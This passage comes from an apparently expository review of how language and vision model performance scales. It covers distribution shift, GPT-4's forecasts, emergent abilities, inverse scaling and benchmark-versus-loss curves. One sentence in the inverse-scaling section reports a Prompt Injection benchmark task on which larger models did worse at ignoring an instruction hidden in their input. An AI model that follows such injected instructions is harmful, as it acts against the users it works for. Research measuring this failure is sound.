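Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10 they trained on random samples of between 1 and 80 per cent of the training images. These changes moved models along the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on shifted ones, but not off it, and the team found the same on several other shifts. This is close to what is needed to extend a scaling law to shifted data, since anyone who could forecast accuracy on familiar images could use the line to predict accuracy on shifted ones. It is good evidence that progress on the training distribution is informative about progress elsewhere. However, these shifts leave the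 task unchanged, so a classifier trained to recognise payphones is still tested on recognising payphones.

In one of the tests in Taori and colleagues, accuracy plotted against ImageNet accuracy followed a sharp bend instead of a line. The test set, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Networks weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance, but above its level each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A forecaster who had seen only the weaker networks would have expected almost no progress. Selecting the images this way caused the bend, so slightly better models can score much higher on a test set that current models fail.

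### Effective robustness and CLIP

Because better models usually do better on both tests, a high score on shifted images does not show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model lies above the line, a quantity they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Here β is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for ordinary models with the same original accuracy. For a model that scores 75 per cent on the original ImageNet test, the line from the 2019 replication gives about 63 per cent on the new one. If the model scored 69 per cent on the new test instead, its effective robustness would be 6 points. An ordinary model would need about 80 per cent on the original test to score 69 per cent on the new one.

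Few models in the 2020 study were more than a point or two above the line. Training methods designed to resist artificial distortions, such as blur or added noise, seldom helped with natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but their results were inconsistent. On the replicated test set, a network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, was 0.23 points below it.

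CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a goldfish". Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that it lost only 6 points on the replicated test set where most ImageNet models lost 12, so the 6-point example above roughly describes CLIP.

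CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, so learning from language did not by itself make the models robust.

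They then used YFCC, another Flickr collection, with about 15 million captioned photographs. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the shifted sets. They also trained a network first on the images alone and then on labels assigned by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7 and 18.8 per cent, and its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. Models trained on this collection, with or without language, lay above the line of models trained on ImageNet. Changing the wording of the descriptions or using CLIP's type of training objective on ImageNet images made little difference.

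Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater diversity of the training images. Their experiments compare sources of images, so they are stronger evidence that the source matters than that diversity is the reason. The researchers rule out size largely because models trained on random subsets of the data in earlier studies stayed on the line. Those subsets were never larger than the standard training sets, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of size might appear only in larger collections. Still, size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the network trained on 300 million images showed no gain. In a close parallel, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data largely determines the curve relating losses in text models.

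The line gave reliable forecasts as long as developers added more of the same data, but it underestimated CLIP because CLIP's developers had changed the data.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

The task in Camelyon17, the hospital dataset in the last row of the table, is to say whether a patch of breast cancer tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new hospital.

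Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a pattern in the scatter. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, again with different seeds. In nearly every network, versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, but a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features widened the range and made the decline obvious. In some networks, the two accuracies first rose together and then moved in opposite directions. Pooling all the networks and keeping only the versions trained for ten passes hid the pattern, which may be why earlier studies missed it. The team also found inverse relations, to varying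 degrees, in four of five further datasets.

Their explanation is that the models rely on spurious cues, features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that judging two kinds of animal by shape gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time in any set of photographs, while judging by background is right 95 per cent of the time in the training set but only 30 per cent in a new set. A classifier that always uses shape scores 85 per cent on both sets. One that uses the background for a random half of the images scores 90 per cent on the training set and 57.5 per cent on the new one, and one that always uses the background scores 95 and 30 per cent. Each point gained on the training set comes with a loss of 5.5 points on the new set, and ordinary training favours the classifier that scores higher on the training set.

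Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. They model a spurious feature as a copy of the right answer plus noise, whose strength depends on the data's source. Adding the feature lowers the error where the noise is weak, but raises it if the noise is strong enough in the new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that a related condition, noisy data combined with irrelevant features, is also enough to turn the correlation negative.

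Teney and colleagues argue that more data from the same source is unlikely to solve the problem, because a biased source remains biased however many samples one draws from it. In the example, the background would still indicate the right label 95 per cent of the time after a million more photographs. Their argument is convincing, but their experiments varied seeds, training time and training methods, not model size, so they are not evidence that larger models do worse on shifted data. The trade-off is also avoidable, since methods that build in knowledge of the task have beaten the best of their Camelyon17 models on both accuracies. It remains unclear how common inverse relations are. Teney and colleagues expect them to become more likely as the shift grows, which would make the neat lines for replicated test sets a poor guide to performance under larger shifts.

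### How often a concept appears in training

CLIP's scores on ImageNet are called "zero-shot" because it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. The term can suggest that the model recognises things it has never seen. To check this, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted the training examples that had each of 4,029 concepts in both the image and the caption. The concepts, mostly objects and scenes, came from 27 test collections. The researchers compared the counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

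Scores rose with frequency, but only along a logarithmic curve:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

If concepts with 1,000 examples score 10 points higher than concepts with 100, concepts need 10,000 examples to score another 10 points higher and 100,000 to score 10 points above that. This pattern appeared across model types, tasks and training datasets.

Common concepts might score higher only because more of their training images resemble the test images. To check, the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, then evaluated models trained on the remaining 150 million. Scores dropped sharply, but concept frequency still predicted them. A test with entirely synthetic data showed the same trend. Most of the evidence, however, compares rare concepts with common ones, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, as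 when a bird species looks much like others. The claim that a model needs ten times as many examples of a concept for each fixed gain in score is an inference from that comparison.

CLIP's broad training data helped it recognise familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar photographs, but it still did much better on objects that appeared often in that data. If the logarithmic curve holds as a collection grows, ten times as much data of the same mix gives every concept ten times as many examples and a similar gain in score, so progress is slow but predictable. For a concept with no examples, the logarithm is undefined, so the curve gives no forecast. A different web collection may not help much either, because Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them.

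### Seven hundred tests in materials science

All the studies so far assume that their test sets are shifted. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined whether materials presumed to be new were meaningfully new to the models. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They repeatedly removed one group of materials from a database, such as every compound containing a certain element or every crystal with a certain symmetry, then trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed group. They ran more than 700 such tests across three databases.

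Here R² measures how well the predicted energies match the reference values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0. When the training data left out a single element, ALIGNN, the neural network that did best on ordinary held-out data, scored above 0.95 in 85 per cent of the tests on one large database. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68 per cent. When the training data left out a type of crystal symmetry instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test.

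These results show less generalisation than they seem to, even though the models had no examples of how the missing element bonds with others. Most of the models describe an element by attributes such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so an unseen element can fall between elements in the training data. Crystals in different symmetry classes can likewise have almost the same structure, because a slight distortion can change the class. Li and colleagues examined the space of these descriptions and found that, in most tasks, the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. High scores did not require scale either. With only about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was left out, compared with 0.93 on ordinary held-out data.

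LLM-Prop, a language model that reads written descriptions of crystals, was the exception: it did well on ordinary held-out data but worst of all the models in most of the missing-element tests. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats an element's name as an arbitrary token, so nothing in its input shows that an unseen element is similar to a known one. If so, a test's distance from the training data depends partly on how the model represents its inputs.

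A few tests were hard for every model. ALIGNN's R² was negative when hydrogen or fluorine was left out of the training data, and ALIGNN also did badly on oxygen. In these cases the test materials lay mainly outside the region that the training data covered. Performance on ordinary held-out data was also a poor guide to which model would do best. A random forest, another decision-tree method, was one of the weaker models on that data but came first or second on all three elements.

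On the hard tests, more training data or longer training improved predictions only marginally or made them worse. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers who test only on mild shifts can overstate the benefits of scaling. This supports the critics more directly than any result in the image studies, because it concerns the effect of scale itself on data unlike the training data. It also narrows the criticism, since most of the tests that looked new were not hard. Comparing how the models represent test and training data gives some indication of whether a test will be hard.

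ALIGNN predicted energies that were consistently too high for compounds of hydrogen and oxygen, but its predictions still correlated with the true values at 0.7 and 0.9, so it could rank the materials fairly well. A linear correction can remove much of this kind of error, though fitting one requires some measurements from the new chemistry.

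## GPT-4: what was predicted and what was not

The curves in the last two sections mostly describe results that researchers already had. OpenAI wrote down forecasts for GPT-4, released in March 2023, before it knew the results. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of these forecasts, one of loss and one of a score on a coding test. OpenAI could not tune such a large training run by trial and error, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably at every scale and used the forecasts to check them.

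### Loss on OpenAI's own code

The loss forecast concerned OpenAI's internal codebase, a large body of computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured their loss on the codebase and fitted a power law with a floor:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute and c is the irreducible loss. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the curve.

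This extrapolation is impressive because GPT-4 used at least 10,000 times the compute of the fitted runs, while in the tests described earlier, the Chinchilla form often became unreliable by 100 times. But OpenAI showed the result only as a point on a chart. It did not publish the fitted constants, the prediction error or GPT-4's compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit or say exactly how accurate it was.

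Strictly speaking, the forecast was for text outside the training distribution, since the codebase came from a different source. OpenAI did not disclose the training mix, but it included internet data, which contains a lot of code, so the private code probably resembled code in the training data. OpenAI did not need a loss-to-loss law, because it measured the small models' loss directly on the codebase.

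### The coding score

HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a chosen set of problems, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left-hand side is 3.2 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 1.6 for a model with a thousandth. Each thousandfold increase in compute halves it, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 0.8. The geometric mean pass rates of the three models are then 4, 20 and 45 per cent.

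Developers usually advertise the average pass rate, which can differ from the geometric mean. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, its average pass rate is 50 per cent but the geometric mean is 30 per cent. A correct forecast of the average logarithm therefore does not fully determine the average pass rate. GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on HumanEval, up from 48.1 per cent for its predecessor GPT-3.5, and the report describes no forecast of that score.

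OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training started, but published them only with the results. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which the report plots, was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

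The choice of problems matters more than the missed prediction. OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to measure. The forecast was therefore about how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that far smaller models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI suspects that the same relationship holds for the remaining problems, but its method cannot test this on problems that the small models never solve.

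### Sudden abilities and harsh scores

Forecasting task scores is much harder if abilities appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Plotted against model size, the score stays near chance over a wide range and then climbs well above it, so a forecast that extended the flat part of the curve would have predicted no progress.

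Several of the examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. One of these tests covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until about 10^23 FLOP.

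Such a curve can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When the largest GPT-3 model, given one example, did no better than chance, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. But more scale was enough: PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, later scored above chance with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3.

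The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better data. They also acknowledge that models may never do well on tasks far outside even a very large training set, which is the critics' main point.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a simpler explanation, that the researchers' choice of score creates the jumps. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer, the probability *p* of getting each token right can rise smoothly with scale, while the probability of getting all *n* tokens right, *p* to the power of *n*, rises sharply. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not. The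 table extends the example.

| Each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss falls by less than 0.1 nats between the last two rows, but the score rises by 55 points. The model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test, and a researcher could easily conclude that it has no ability.

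Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on multiplication and addition with GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original, stricter metric. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

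On BIG-Bench, over 92 per cent of the cases that researchers had labelled emergent were scored either by exact match with the right answer or by all-or-nothing marking of a multiple-choice question. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores, because commonly used scores will account for many jumps in performance whatever causes them.

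The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI's coding forecast could work. If the chance of a correct answer is *p* to the power of *n*, then minus its logarithm is *n* times the loss per token. When the loss per token follows a power law in compute, so does this quantity, and OpenAI's formula has this form. Taking logarithms before extrapolating offsets the effect of requiring every token to be correct. Real coding problems fit this calculation less well, since many different programs can pass the same test.

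Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still at chance. But they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would begin to rise. Forecasting a score from a smoother measure requires knowing how to convert that measure into the score.

The conversion can fail. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* recommends counting wrong tokens, but *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that this works badly on a task that requires unscrambling words. The number of wrong tokens fell steadily at first and then levelled off, and it correlated only weakly with the share of words that the models recovered exactly. Even a perfect forecast of that number would therefore have helped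 little in predicting the share.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. On three tasks that require a written answer, Wei and colleagues saw the jump under every score they tried. This is suggestive but not decisive, because several scores can be strict in similar ways. Experiments with continuous measures provide better evidence.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, including HellaSwag, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored near chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their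 scores gradually rose. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score. This suggests that loss is enough to compare two models trained on the same text, even if they differ in size and training length. But a forecaster who saw only checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 nats would have had no sign that scores on those four tests would improve.

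To answer the objection about harsh scores, Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the turning point remained. They then tried the Brier score, one of the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. This score, where lower is better, adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

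The Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but this did not mean that the models had learned to answer the questions. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues found that their models' scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss had fallen below 2.2.

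This is a good answer to the claim that continuous scores always reveal gradual progress, at least for the two exams. Du and colleagues did not run the same check on the mathematics problems. Their threshold also doesn't carry over to models with different training text or a different tokenizer, because the loss depends on both. Once one model has passed a threshold, developers using the same data can work out how much compute another model needs to reach it. But they cannot tell from the loss curve where a threshold lies before any model has passed it, or whether there is another at a lower loss.

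Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ in their random seeds. It measures each model's error by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously with the loss on each token. The results still fell into two clusters instead of spreading around one average. A forecast for a single large run can then at best give the odds that the model will acquire the ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine jumps.

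Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous examples, especially arithmetic. When small models have a slight skill at a task, more test questions or a continuous score can make it measurable, giving forecasters something to extrapolate. Changing the score does not help when small models perform at chance even on a continuous score.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

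In principle, a lower loss could also come with a lower score. To find such cases, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. They received 99 entries over two rounds and gave third prizes to 11, but no entry met the standard for a first or second prize. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of them private, so that contestants could not pick questions to suit the quirks of one model family. They also asked people to answer a sample of each winning task, and at least 98 per cent of those answers agreed with the official ones.

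In several winning tasks, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In one called Redefine, the prompt might say that π now stands for 462 and then ask a question that depends on the new meaning. Larger models were more likely to use the old meaning. This result is directly relevant to novel tasks, because the model has to follow a new rule that conflicts with its training text. McKenzie and colleagues attribute other cases to models imitating human errors in logic or solving an easier task that resembles the real one.

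Each question in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision. For example, a bet with a 95 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 5 per cent chance of winning 5 is a bad decision even if the player wins, because the expected result is a loss of 47.25 dollars. The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In all of them, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can learn the false rule that a winning bet was a good one. Among the earlier models, the larger ones made this mistake more often.

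OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. Google researchers had already seen similar reversals with PaLM, whose largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) added PaLM to the curves and found that performance still fell steadily with scale on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, performance first fell and then rose. On the remaining task, PaLM improved with scale throughout.

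They speculate, without having tested it, that medium-sized models learn the easier, misleading task, which small models cannot do and large models can ignore. In the bet example, a small model would guess, a medium one would go by the result, and a large one would work out the odds.

On several tasks with U-shaped curves, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, or still near chance. On four other tasks, including Redefine, performance kept getting worse with scale. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened the curve for Redefine and made the other three U-shaped, so even the direction of a trend can depend on the prompt. On McKenzie and colleagues' Prompt Injection task, by contrast, performance improved with scale before it got worse. That task required models to ignore an instruction hidden in their input.

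A contest that offers prizes for examples of inverse scaling can show that it exists, but measuring how common it is requires a count over tasks that weren't chosen to show it. Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models, at least on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models with up to 405 billion parameters and finds that larger ones did worse on between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of the questions in standard benchmarks. These questions were selected by their results, so chance may account for some of them. OpenAI had also noticed that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes worsened with scale, which is one reason to forecast averages over groups of problems.

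### Forecasting a score and foreseeing an ability

OpenAI names the contest tasks as examples of abilities that "remain hard to predict", and it reports GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect as a finding, not a successful forecast. It also describes no forecast for the professional and academic exams that take up much of the report. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI could not have worked out that change directly from the loss curve.

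GPT-4 also provides little evidence about the BIG-Bench tasks behind much of the debate over emergence. OpenAI discovered that the training data accidentally included parts of BIG-Bench, so it left the benchmark out of its results.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and a transformed coding score while the model was still in training. The coding forecast is a counterexample to the view that scaling laws predict only perplexity. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that an ability becomes predictable once someone finds a measure of it that changes smoothly with scale. But OpenAI had to choose the test beforehand, and it needed small models that could sometimes pass it. Predicting which abilities a larger model will gain would mean naming tasks that no existing model can do and estimating when one will succeed. A curve fitted to HumanEval contains no information about such tasks.

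In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Such forecasts would test the criticism much better than the two in the report if they were published before the results and covered tasks on which small models fail completely.

OpenAI was still using its own code to measure progress in 2025, when it released a larger model, GPT-4.5. The evidence is second-hand. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes, quotes an error-prone transcript of a video in which OpenAI staff discuss the training. One speaker calls the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it is not public. The speaker explains that if held-out text is too similar to the training data, a change that only makes a model better at memorising will seem to make it more intelligent.

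According to the same notes, a speaker said that the test loss of GPT models is predictable, and that a lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The speakers mentioned common sense and a better grasp of nuance and context. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that internal testers found the model warm and intuitive, and also credits it with stronger aesthetic intuition. Some of this may come from the new methods the system card describes for training the model to follow human intent, rather than from the lower loss. These improvements may well be real, but nobody could have predicted them from a loss curve.

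## Forty-six benchmark tasks plotted against loss

Outsiders can recalculate the forecasts for one set of smaller models, unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, because the developers released all their results. A second team has since used the same numbers to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They tested the models on 46 tasks from an evaluation suite by the company MosaicML. The tasks are ordinary benchmarks in areas such as school science, reading comprehension, common sense, quiz questions, simple arithmetic and law-school entrance exams. Most of them resemble material that is common on the web, so a failure to predict these scores would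 be a failure on tasks that are mostly not very novel.

### A smooth curve for the average

Gadre and colleagues forecast scores in two steps. They began by adapting the Chinchilla form to "over-trained" models, which developers train on more text than is optimal for the compute so that the finished model is small and cheap to run. If M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and the two exponents in the Chinchilla form are equal, the loss is

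L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Over-training shifts this curve but leaves its exponent η unchanged. The next step goes from loss to errors:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Err is the share of questions that a model gets wrong, averaged over the tasks with equal weight. The constant ε is the error rate that the curve approaches at very high loss, and k and γ determine how the error rate falls as loss falls. Because exp(L) is the perplexity, the formula is also a power law in perplexity.

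The table applies both formulas, with the study's reported constants, to models trained on RedPajama with 20 tokens per parameter. The loss is measured on held-out C4 text, the study's usual evaluation set for all three collections.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on C4 (nats) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 million | 8.2 billion | 3.17 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 2.79 | 56% |
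| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 2.46 | 48% |

The second step down the table lowers the loss slightly less than the first but removes slightly more errors. If the curve is taken literally, 26 per cent of answers would still be wrong at the irreducible loss of 1.84 nats.

These error rates are averages over 17 of the 46 tasks. The team included a task if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. This was a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it keeps only tasks that quite small models have begun to learn, much as OpenAI kept only coding problems that small models sometimes solved. The rule excluded MMLU, the law-school questions, and a test of translation from invented languages, which was one of the few tasks with an element of novelty.

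Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the last row to within 0.05 per cent of its actual value. They had fitted the error curve to six smaller models that together used about a twentieth of the larger model's compute. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because the same forecast missed by 0.14 per cent for C4 and 2.94 per cent for RefinedWeb. A forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama missed by 3.6 per cent, which is still a good result.

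The forecast depended heavily on the largest of the six models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the relative error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 per cent to 10.64 per cent, which is an error of about 5 percentage points. By contrast, five models with 1/300 of the compute were enough to predict loss to within 0.7 per cent.

The average error over all 46 tasks was also predictable, to within 3 per cent. Tasks on which every model guesses make this average easier to predict, because they add almost the same error for every model.

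The method was much less accurate for single tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the table gives the gap between the predicted and true error rates as a percentage of the true rate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
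| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

The single-task fits were also unstable. Dropping the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the RefinedWeb fit cut the prediction error on HellaSwag from 82 to 6.5 per cent, while dropping it from the C4 fit raised the error on OpenBookQA from 17 to 96 per cent. A curve with three free constants fitted to only five or six points can change a lot when one point is removed. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave accurate forecasts of single tasks to future work.

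### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie and colleagues plotted performance on each of 46 tasks against validation loss and looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. They found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 tasks (39 per cent) and sorted the other 28 into five irregular classes. The scores in the table are invented to show the shape of each class.

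| Class | What happens as loss falls | Scores of five models, from highest loss to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | the score rises along a simple curve | 30, 34, 39, 45, 52 |
| Inverse | the score gets worse | 48, 46, 43, 40, 38 |
| Nonmonotonic | the score changes direction | 25, 33, 38, 31, 27 |
| Noisy | the score jumps about | 30, 42, 33, 49, 41 |
| Trendless | the score goes nowhere | 25, 27, 24, 26, 25 |
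| Breakthrough | the score stays flat, then climbs along an S-curve | 1, 1, 2, 20, 55 |

CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, is one of the nonmonotonic tasks. It is also among the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues selected, so their selection did not remove all the irregular curves.

Models can still improve a great deal on tasks outside the 39 per cent, as they do on breakthrough tasks. Those tasks are irregular because it is hard to predict from the early part of an S-curve when the climb will start or where it will end.

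Some of the irregularity also comes from the tests. Two of the 46 have only 32 questions, and on a test that short, a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent will typically score about 9 points above or below that. Another task, SIQA, had wrong answers marked as correct in a version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their runs. Lourie and colleagues say they excluded SIQA for this reason, though their total is still 46.

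A flat curve in models of this size also doesn't show that performance will stay flat in larger ones. But these are well-known tests that developers use, and for most of them, a forecaster with the same small models would have had no simple line to extend.

### How an average hides its parts

Average accuracy can rise gradually as loss falls, even when accuracy on each task jumps from 0 to 100 per cent. For example, if models master four tasks when their loss falls below 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 nats respectively, their average accuracy rises from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and then 100 per cent. With hundreds of such tasks, the average would look like a smooth curve.

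In this example, the average at any loss is the share of tasks whose threshold the models have passed. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how the thresholds are spread over the chosen tasks. Extending the curve requires assuming that the remaining thresholds continue the pattern, and it can't be used to predict which task comes next. Loss is also an average, so its curve can stay smooth even when models acquire a rare skill.

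Averaging also reduces noise. If each of 17 tasks strays from a common trend by about 10 points, independently of the others, their average strays by 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. Falling scores on some tasks can offset unusually fast rises on others.

Averaging makes performance predictable only if the tasks do not all deviate from the trend together. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, four benchmarks all began to improve at about the same training loss, so their average would have stayed flat and then turned upwards. A predictable average therefore comes partly from mixing tasks that models learn at different times. It is good evidence that a larger model will do better on tests of this general kind, but weak evidence about any one of them. Forecasting a particular ability, such as writing a working computer virus, means predicting performance on a single task.

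### What happens when the setup changes

Even a clean curve depends on the choice of training text, validation text and test. Lourie and colleagues showed this with CoQA, in which a model answers a series of conversational questions about a passage. When they plotted scores against loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4, because they reached good scores at a higher loss. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, the models trained on C4 looked better.

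Each model's CoQA score is the same on both plots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on RedPajama and a model trained on C4 both score 40 per cent. The RedPajama model has a loss of 2.8 on C4 text and 1.5 on code, while the C4 model has losses of 2.7 and 2.2. The RedPajama model has the higher loss on C4 text, so on the first plot RedPajama seems to give more ability for the same loss, but on the second plot C4 seems to, because the C4 model has the higher loss on code. This is probably because C4 contains little code. A model trained on C4 has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss on code as a RedPajama model, and that also makes it better at English.

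Gadre and colleagues had similarly warned that using a single loss to compare models trained on different text can mislead. They also found that, for models trained on C4, loss on code was often hard to extrapolate. Loss on German was much easier to extrapolate, with a largest error of 7.6 per cent, even though C4 has been filtered for English.

The reversal matters to a forecaster only if developers change their training or validation text between generations of models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such changes also shift the curve that relates one loss to another.

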